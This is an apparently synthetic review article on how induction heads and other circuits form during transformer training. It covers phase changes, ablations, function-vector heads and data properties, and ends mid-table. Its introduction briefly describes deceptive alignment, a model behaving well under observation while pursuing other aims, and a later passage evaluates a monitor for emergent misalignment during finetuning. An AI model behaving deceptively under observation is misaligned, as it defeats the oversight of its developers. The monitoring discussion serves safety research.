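# How interpretable structures form in neural networks during training, and how to detect them early

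## Attention heads, circuits and what counts as early detection

A neural network starts training with random weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and training adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the method the network ends up using, but in some networks researchers have examined the trained weights and found parts that carry out small algorithms a person can follow. A circuit is a set of such parts that together perform an identifiable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for circuits and tests them. One branch of it studies when a circuit forms during training, what makes it form, and whether measurements inside the network can detect a circuit before its effects appear in the network's behaviour.

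The most studied example is the induction head, a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form within a short stretch of training, and most later work on the subject starts from that result.

Much of the interest in early detection comes from AI safety. A behavioural test can reveal a capability only once the model has it, and only if somebody thought to test for it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users still discover unknown capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a large model is trained. Abrupt changes during training make such capabilities harder to anticipate, because a model can fail a test at one checkpoint (a saved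 copy of its weights) and pass it comfortably at the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing something else. Warning signs inside the model would give developers time to write the right tests or stop the training run.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

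A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and ln 50,000, or about 10.8, if it considered all 50,000 tokens equally likely. Training lowers the average loss over billions of tokens, so a new ability that helps on only a few of them barely changes the loss curve that engineers watch.

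Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and each attention head works with only 64 or 128 of them, so different components can store information in the same vector without overwriting each other's.

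Transformer layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress in understanding them. This is a large omission, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The clean account of circuits below comes from models without MLPs.

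### What an attention head does

An attention head performs two operations, and it helps to keep them apart.

One operation in an attention head, called the query-key (QK) operation, determines how much the head attends to each position. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector from the residual stream at each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one.

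The other, the output-value (OV) operation, determines what the head copies. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. At position i, the head therefore adds W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the attention from i to j. The query and key matrices affect only A, while the value and output matrices affect only what is copied for a given A. A head can therefore attend to the right position without copying anything useful, or be able to copy useful information but attend to the wrong position.

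Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention-only model with one layer of such heads amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules under which an earlier token and the current one together favour a particular next token. A head might learn that "mind" is likely when "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", and that "bay" is likely when the current token is "at" instead. Because looking and copying are separate, the same head must also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and the researchers often found such errors. These rules concern particular tokens, and none of them is the general rule "predict whatever followed this token last time".

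### The induction circuit

The general rule requires two heads. Suppose a text has token A at position 10, token B at position 11, and A again at position 50. If the pattern repeats, the next token is B, so the model needs to move information from position 11 to position 50. But B could be any token, so position 11 is relevant only because A comes just before it.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 11 attends to position 10 and writes A's identity into the stream at position 11. The vector there now encodes, in separate dimensions, that the current token is B and that the previous token was A. In a later layer, the induction head at position 50 forms a query from A. Its keys read the dimensions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 11. The head's OV operation then reads B's identity and raises the logit of B. The induction head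 attends to B rather than to the earlier A because the previous-token head has in effect shifted every key forward by one place. When the text contains no earlier A, the induction head attends mostly to the first token and adds almost nothing. Many heads show this pattern, which researchers call an attention sink.

The standard circuit needs two layers because the attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. Before any head acts, the vector at position 11 contains B and nothing about the token before it, so no head can distinguish this B from a B that followed some other token. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output, so the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer.

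Olsson and colleagues found exceptions to the standard circuit. In models they built with "smeared" keys, where each key is a trainable blend of the keys at the current and previous positions, a single layer is enough for induction. They also saw evidence of a different route in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. This second route uses no previous-token head, so anyone who watches for previous-token heads as an early sign of induction is assuming that the architecture favours the standard circuit.

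In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested how well the two-step account describes real two-layer attention-only transformers. He replaced the attention that each head computes with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of it. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Also matching on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

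The cleanest test of the whole circuit is to give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The tokens in the first pass are unpredictable, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the best possible average loss is 10.8 nats. On the second pass, a working induction circuit brings the loss close to zero. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint on small models, calls the drop in loss between the two passes the copy advantage and measured it in Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints. It was 0.022 nats after about 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint he examined. The second figure can be compared only roughly with 10.8, because a model trained on ordinary text does not treat all tokens as equally likely, but an advantage that large means that the model has gone from not copying at all to copying most of the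 sequence.

### Scores and ablation

Researchers follow these components through training with a few standard scores, most of which Olsson and colleagues defined:

- The previous-token score is a head's average attention from each token to the one just before it, on ordinary text.
- The prefix-matching score uses 25 random tokens repeated four times. It is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after that token's earlier copies. (The paper's appendix has "preceded" at this point, which contradicts its own definition.)
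- The copying score measures how far a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to the other tokens in the sample. It runs from −1 to 1.
- The in-context learning score is the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. In-context learning is improvement from information in the prompt, with no change of weights, so a more negative score means more of it.

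Using random tokens prevents a head from scoring well by knowing which words usually go together. By this definition, an induction head both matches prefixes and copies. A head can score much higher on one than the other. For example, a head that helps with translation in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

The in-context learning score measures much more than copying, and many mechanisms might contribute to it. It is usually about −0.4 nats in trained models, which means the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start. This gain is small compared with the 9.7 nats on repeated nonsense.

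All these scores are continuous, so the step at which a head "formed" depends on the threshold chosen for its score. Howe, for example, counts a previous-token head as formed once its score reaches 0.10, and the capability as present once the copy advantage is at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations.

Scores measure what a head does, but not what depends on it. To test that, researchers ablate the head by replacing its output with zeros, then run the model again and see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two versions. In a full ablation, everything downstream changes. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher first records where every head attends, then removes the head's output while holding those attention patterns fixed. The previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by steering the induction head's attention, so a pattern-preserving ablation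 leaves that contribution in place and makes the previous-token head look less important than it is. Ablations are also harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP that had only adapted to its output, or another head can compensate for the missing one.

### Three meanings of "early"

Early detection can mean detecting a structure well before training ends, or detecting it before the related capability appears. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form in large models perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. In-context learning improves in the same window, so someone who detects the heads as they form learns of the capability early in the run but gets no advance notice of it.

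Detecting a change in behaviour early requires a signal that changes before the behaviour does. A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks a mechanism's growth. It can provide this signal if the mechanism grows for some time before its effects show, though by then the mechanism has already partly formed.

The most demanding kind of early detection is predicting a component before it exists. In Pythia at 1.07 billion training tokens, Howe found a previous-token score of 0.37 when the best induction score was still 0.019. The previous-token score measures one half of the induction circuit, which formed before the other half. A forecast based only on the training data and settings could be made before training starts, but it would give the same formation time for every run with those settings, whatever the seed (the random number that fixes a run's initial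 weights and data order).

### Lead time and false alarms

Early warnings can be judged by their lead time and false-alarm rate. Lead time is the number of training steps or tokens from the alarm to the capability's emergence in behaviour. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off an alarm among those in which the capability never appears. Both measures are needed, because an alarm at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Triggering the alarm only when the model passes the behavioural test would eliminate false alarms but provide no advance warning.

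Some versions of the second failure are easy to mistake for success. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the runs would develop induction, with a correlation of 0.977. A simple threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, predicted the order exactly as well. But the head formed a median of 975 steps before induction emerged, and the loss crossed its threshold a median of only 50 steps before, so the loss rule was detecting the change while it happened.

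*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a similar case from finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. Its monitor had a false-positive rate of only 2%. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the danger point could be dated, the alarm came before the danger point in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero.

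The same confusion arises outside training. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that should warn before a model starts repeating itself in a loop as it writes. Every looping response runs to the length limit, so a rule that checks only length separates bad responses from good ones almost perfectly, but it fires too late to prevent the loop. They therefore fixed the permitted share of false alarms in advance and measured when each alarm came relative to the start of the loop. They also compared each monitor with alarms placed at random, since a random alarm will sometimes come before the loop by luck.

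The measured lead time also depends on how often researchers save checkpoints. The larger models of Olsson and colleagues have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most at twice the step count of the previous one. If a signal appears at one checkpoint and the behaviour at the next, the true lead might be a few steps or many thousands.

False alarms are harder to count because they require runs in which the capability never arrives. A run stopped too soon doesn't qualify, since the capability might have arrived later. Howe made blocked runs, in which induction could not form, by either removing all repetition from the training data or giving the model a single layer. The previous-token signal gave no false alarms in ten runs without repetition. He then designed a second artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful in its own right, and the same signal gave a false alarm in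 all ten blocked runs. A signal's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of training data. The counts are also small, and even zero alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

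## Induction heads and the phase change in language models (2022)

Because induction heads and in-context learning appear together early in training, Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hypothesized that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in large language models. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and the hypothesis has held up less well than the observation that the two appear together.

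### The models and the phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half with attention only. These were trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Another set of small models was trained only on books, to check whether the choice of data mattered. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The remaining few were used to test a change to the architecture.

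The comparison covers many model sizes and several architectures. But the team trained each model only once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the comparison can't show how much the timing varies from one seed to another.

In models with more than one layer, four things change in the same window, which they put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens:

- The in-context learning score grows in size from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stays there for the rest of training.
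- The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly, which means that induction heads have formed.
- The loss curve has a bump, a short period in which the loss falls faster than it did just before or just after. Nowhere else in training does the curve depart from its steady flattening.
- The model's predictions start to change in a different direction. To see this, the team recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted these lists of losses along the two directions in which they vary most. The path of each model turns sharply in the window.

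They named this window the phase change, by loose analogy with melting ice. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of the four changes. The models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way as the others. Later researchers studied what in the data sets its timing and why it is so abrupt.

The bump is unusual because most new abilities, such as arithmetic, help on too few tokens to show up in the loss curve. Copying helps on a great many. The team compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window, and found that most of the differences involved repeated words. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying would produce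 this mistake, whereas a general improvement in English would not.

The timing of the phase change is somewhat uncertain. In their description of the small models, Olsson and colleagues give an earlier range for it, about 1 to 3 billion tokens. This weakens their claim that the phase change doesn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, because the learning rate of the small models rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The rising learning rate can't fully explain the phase change, however, since one-layer models trained on the same schedule don't show one.

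### Six arguments and their ratings

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for their hypothesis and rated how strongly each one supports two claims: that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. They rated the evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs and large models. The table leaves out the small models with MLPs.

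| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Some: medium; most: medium (correlational) | Some: medium; most: medium (correlational) |
| 2. Changing the architecture moves both together | Some: medium; most: medium (interventional) | Some: weak; most: weak (interventional) |
| 3. Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Some: strong; most: strong (causal) | No rating |
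| 4. Some induction heads do more abstract work | No rating | Both: "plausibility" |
| 5. The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | Some: strong; most: weak (mechanistic) | Some: medium (mechanistic); most: no rating |
| 6. Large models look like small ones | No rating | Both: "analogy" |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the overall case as strong for small attention-only models and medium for large ones. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, the medium rating comes from Argument 1 alone. The other arguments are rated weaker for this claim or not rated.

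Argument 1 is that two sharp changes coincide in dozens of models, which would be very unlikely if they were unrelated. Over 75% of the final in-context learning appears within the window. But the coincidence is weaker evidence for the large models, because they have few checkpoints. A common cause could also explain the pattern. Perhaps models first learn to make their layers work together during the window, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. Induction heads might then account for only part of the improvement.

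### Moving the phase change with smeared keys

Argument 2 rests on an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads became easier to form. An ordinary induction head relies on a previous-token head to shift its keys. The team removed the need for one by giving every attention head a "smeared" key:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, k_{j−1} is the key one position earlier, and α is a number each head learns during training, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when σ(α) is 1, but when σ(α) is near 0, it attends to each position based on the token before that position.

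In the earlier example, the text has A at position 10, B at position 11 and A again at position 50. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at position 11 is the key for A. The query from position 50 matches keys for A, so the head attends to position 11 and copies B. This lets a single head in a single layer do what normally takes two heads in two layers. The change in architecture makes this possible, but the model still has to learn it during training.

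If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner because they no longer have to build a previous-token head first. If they are only one of several sources, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results fit the idea that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. In both smeared-key models, in-context learning appeared at the same time as the induction heads.

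By making induction heads easier to form, this experiment directly tests whether their formation causes in-context learning to develop. Ablating a head at the end of training can't establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it only shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Another component might have provided the capability first, with the head taking over later, or later layers might have come to depend on the head for reasons unrelated to how the capability arose. If something else determined when in-context learning appeared, such as the amount of text the model had seen, making the heads easier to form should not have changed the timing.

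The smeared-key result also counts against the common cause suggested above, because the improvement appeared even in a one-layer model, where no attention head can read another's output. The improvement therefore does not require learning to combine attention layers, although doing so could still bring further mechanisms in deeper models.

Smeared keys do more than make induction heads easier to form, however. They let every head use the preceding token for any purpose, so a one-layer model could also learn other rules that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. They present no smeared-key model with more than two layers, and they rate the argument weak for large models because these could well have other mechanisms or change mechanisms later in training.

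### Removing heads from finished and unfinished models

For Argument 3, Olsson and colleagues removed each attention head of the small models in turn, at every checkpoint, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts each time. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations, and the main results come from the pattern-preserving ones.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The team also compared the effect of each ablation, token by token, with the change in the model's predictions over the phase change. Removing an induction head partly reversed the change in predictions.

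The study's best evidence comes from zeroing heads in attention-only models. With attention patterns held fixed, such a model's output is nearly a sum of one term from each head plus a term that depends only on the current token. The current token alone can't provide any learning from context, so the heads must provide all of it, and zeroing a head removes its contribution. In models with MLPs, the output is no longer such a sum, so the team lowered the rating from strong to medium for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models of this kind. These models also produced some odd results. In the six-layer one, removing a particular induction head changed in-context learning in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the team had no explanation.

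Removing most of the heads that were *not* induction heads made the model worse but increased its measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damaged model can no longer predict certain tokens in the normal way, so it has more to gain from the context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models. Ablating every head quickly takes more compute as models grow, because there are more heads to remove and each run takes more compute. The strongest kind of evidence is therefore missing for the models that the hypothesis is about.

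### The case for large models

The last three arguments are meant to fill this gap. For Argument 4, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test for induction on random tokens and also do something more sophisticated. One head copies repeated text literally. Another helps to translate between English, French and German. When the model writes a sentence that has already appeared in another language, this head attends to the word in the earlier version that should be translated next, even where the word order differs.

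A third head recognizes categories. The team gave the model lines such as "July bird" and "blue pear", each followed by a number for its category: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit. When the model was about to write a number, the head directed about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same category. It often skipped lines from other categories that shared a word with the current one. The head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying, so it meets the strict definition of an induction head.

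Olsson and colleagues propose that such heads follow a looser version of the induction rule. The heads attend to something earlier that is similar to A, rather than an exact copy, and then predict something similar to what followed it. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of three hand-picked heads from a model with 1,600. The team didn't test whether removing the heads made translation or categorization worse.

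Argument 5 is based on how induction heads work. An induction head searches the earlier text for a similar case and copies the outcome, which statisticians call a nearest-neighbour method. Such methods improve with more cases to search, so induction heads should help more at the 500th token than at the 50th. In the two-layer attention-only model that the team had fully worked out, the only rival explanation was simpler heads that copy without matching, but one-layer models also have those heads and show no jump. The argument makes it nearly certain that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it gives no way to calculate how much. It is therefore rated as weak evidence that they account for most of it, even in small models. For models with MLPs, the team could not work out the mechanism from the weights.

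Argument 6 extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through similar phase changes, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after, and both form induction heads. If large models relied on something else, Olsson and colleagues would expect at least one of the measurements to show it. But they note that large models have many more heads and can use combinations of heads that small models can't. If these combinations also form during the phase change, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do in models above some size.

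The position of induction heads differs with model size. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, where they act directly on the prediction. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the network, where many later layers can rework their output. This difference makes it less safe to assume that the heads do the same job in large models, though it doesn't refute the extrapolation from small ones.

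Some early evidence from outside Anthropic suggested that other large models also have induction heads. In a comment published with the study, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a family of public models, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He did not test how much in-context learning depended on them.

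### What the in-context learning score leaves out

All of the quantitative evidence above uses the in-context learning score, which compares only the 50th and 500th tokens. After the phase change, the score is about the same in nearly every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Hardly anyone who has used models of both sizes would agree that the smallest learns from its context as well as the largest, as the score implies. The score misses at least three things.

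Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, long before the 50th token used in the comparison. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount, so the researchers still found little difference between sizes when they tried other positions.

The score also doesn't reflect changes in the baseline loss. If a model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 nats between the two positions early in training, and from 2.4 to 2.0 at the end, the score is 0.4 both times. But by the end the model has already learned the easy predictions, and the remaining gain may depend on different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues accept this, and say their case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

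The most serious omission is few-shot learning, in which a model is given several worked examples of a task in its prompt and then has to do the next one. This is what most researchers mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues knew this, but chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, while acknowledging that it can't isolate particular abilities. They therefore tested their hypothesis only for loss late in a text, and few-shot learning needed a separate test.

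### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt ran that test on 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with attention heads that produce function vectors, which are compact internal summaries of a task. For example, if a prompt gives pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", certain heads write a vector that represents "give the opposite". When researchers add this vector to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. Two research groups independently discovered function vectors after the 2022 study.

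To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the model's output for the correct answer. A head whose averaged output restores the correct answer has a high function-vector score.

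The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score barely overlapped. In seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores are still related. Function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. An ablation that removes the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some of the heads that carry function vectors.

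Yin and Steinhardt tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt, while they removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. When they ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier researchers had found. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top 2% of heads for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

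The comparison is somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens, but they selected function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, so function-vector heads should be expected to matter for those tasks. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their induction score also measures only where a head attends, so it would include the few heads in Olsson and colleagues' larger models that match prefixes but make the matched token less likely. Olsson and colleagues did not count these as induction heads. Neither problem explains why removing up to a fifth of a large model's heads, chosen by induction score, does no more harm than removing heads at random.

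On the 2022 loss measure, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Removing them caused a larger reduction in the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th token, though the difference shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement with the earlier work. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head didn't affect the improvement much more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations of small models with MLPs, but the methods differ. Olsson and colleagues zeroed one head at a time and fixed the attention patterns, while Yin and Steinhardt replaced whole groups of heads with their average output and spared heads that scored highly as both induction and function-vector heads.

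### Induction heads as precursors

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and strengthened sharply. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Early on, their induction scores were comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads, and the scores then declined as the function-vector scores rose. They found no movement the other way. Heads that finished training as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout. (Later studies looked at such turnover among heads more generally.)

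Induction may be a stepping stone, with models first learning to copy and some of the copying heads then developing into something more useful. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads that seem to switch might do both jobs at once, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which would be odd if those heads needed induction to work. They propose, but did not run, an experiment that removes induction heads during training to see how function-vector heads then develop. This would be the counterpart, for few-shot learning, of the smeared-key experiment. Without it, the stepping-stone account rests on the order of events.

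The timing gives some reason to take that account seriously. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise around when induction heads appear, about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads do. Something other than mature function-vector heads must support that early rise, and induction heads are the obvious candidate. Ablating heads in finished models can't show whether induction heads are responsible, for the same reason it couldn't show what caused the phase change.

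### What remains of the 2022 claim

The phase change itself is well supported. Yin and Steinhardt found the same early, sharp rise of induction heads in all seven Pythia models, which a different organization trained on different data. Their study includes no small attention-only models, so the claim that induction heads supply nearly all the in-context learning in those models also stands.

Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models depends on how the term is defined. They help lower loss late in a text, probably more than function-vector heads do, but neither study showed that they account for most of that reduction. For few-shot learning, the 2022 hypothesis looks wrong in fully trained models above about a billion parameters, because these models keep reasonable accuracy without their induction heads as long as the strongest function-vector heads remain.

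The function-vector results also suggest another reading of the abstract heads in Argument 4. Labelling "July bird" correctly after a list of labelled examples is a few-shot task, so the head that helped with it might have been one of the minority that score highly on both measures. If so, its success is weak evidence about induction heads in general. Olsson and colleagues could not check this in 2022 because no one had yet defined a function-vector score.

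Induction heads are a limited early signal of few-shot ability. Their formation shows that a model has begun to copy from its context, which happens less than 1% of the way through training in Pythia. Few-shot accuracy in the same models keeps improving for the remaining 142,000 steps, and the heads that matter most for it appear only after about a tenth of the run.

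## Which training data make induction heads form (2022–2026)

An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier match, so it lowers the loss only where recurring tokens have the same successor as before. This happens often in ordinary text. In the 41.7-billion-token training set of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could correctly predict 13.2 billion tokens (31.7%) by this kind of copying.

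A network may also be able to predict repeated tokens without copying them. If "Eiffel Tower" appears twice in an article, a model can predict the second "Tower" by copying it from the first mention or by having memorized that "Tower" follows "Eiffel". Copying therefore helps most when the text repeats itself and memorizing is difficult or unreliable.

### Copying and memorizing in an image task

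Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) compared these two strategies in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

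In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. The network could solve a bursty sequence either by copying the label from the context or by remembering it from earlier training. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random and the ninth had usually not appeared among the first eight, so the network usually had to remember the label.

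Chan and colleagues used two tests to find out which strategy a network had learned. To test for copying, they used characters that the network had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. To test for memorizing, they used familiar characters and made sure the ninth had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so guessing was right about once in 1,600 tries.

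Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences copied better and memorized worse. Copying also required many different characters in the training data. With 90% of sequences bursty, copying improved and memorizing declined as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. Copying improved again with 12,800 characters, which the team created by rotating and reflecting the images. A likely reason is that the network has few chances to memorize each rare character's label, while every bursty sequence trains the same copying rule.

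Copying also improved when the team made memorized labels less reliable. In one experiment, each character had several possible labels and kept the same one only within a sequence. In another, they compared characters that always appeared as the same image with characters whose image varied. To their surprise, more variation led to more copying, even though it made the characters harder to recognize. Variation interfered with memorizing more than with copying.

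None of these networks kept both abilities at a high level, although large language models clearly have both. The difference came from how often each character appeared. These networks had seen all characters equally often, whereas word frequencies in a language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks copied without memorizing. As α rose, they memorized the ten most common characters better and copied less. At α = 3, three characters made up 97% of the data. At α = 1, the networks did both well, presumably because memorizing helped with the common characters and copying still helped with the rare ones. Natural languages also have an α of about 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

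The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention heads, never copied better than chance on the same data, even after a broad search over their settings.

These results describe only the networks' behaviour, since the team did not look for induction heads inside them. Gautam Reddy later analysed the mechanism in a similar task. Some networks copied early in training and then shifted towards memorizing.

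### How often text repeats, and how reliably

Burstiness combines two properties of text, *frequency* and *reliability*. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider measured them separately in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (2025), a study they extended in 2026. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

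Their example is the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F has nothing after it. Only two of the four repeats are reliable, so the reliability is 0.5.

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text so that they could vary frequency and reliability independently. They used CC100, a collection of web pages, to estimate how likely each token is to follow another, and then forced the text to repeat at chosen rates. They trained 50 two-layer transformers with a context of 64 tokens, one for each combination of the two properties.

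Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not at a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of complete repeats (5% of tokens). This makes sense if the head's mistakes substantially increase the loss, because a head that always copies would be right half the time in the first text and only a tenth of the time in the second.

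The frontier between the combinations that produced induction heads and those that didn't is roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

By this formula, the required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. The curve is approximate, since heads also formed slightly below it, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3. Each combination had only one model, so the random seed could also have changed whether heads formed at points near the curve.

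Natural text does not obey this frontier. Aoyama and colleagues measured both properties in four public training sets, using the tokenizer of GPT-2 to divide the text into tokens:

| Training set | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
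| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

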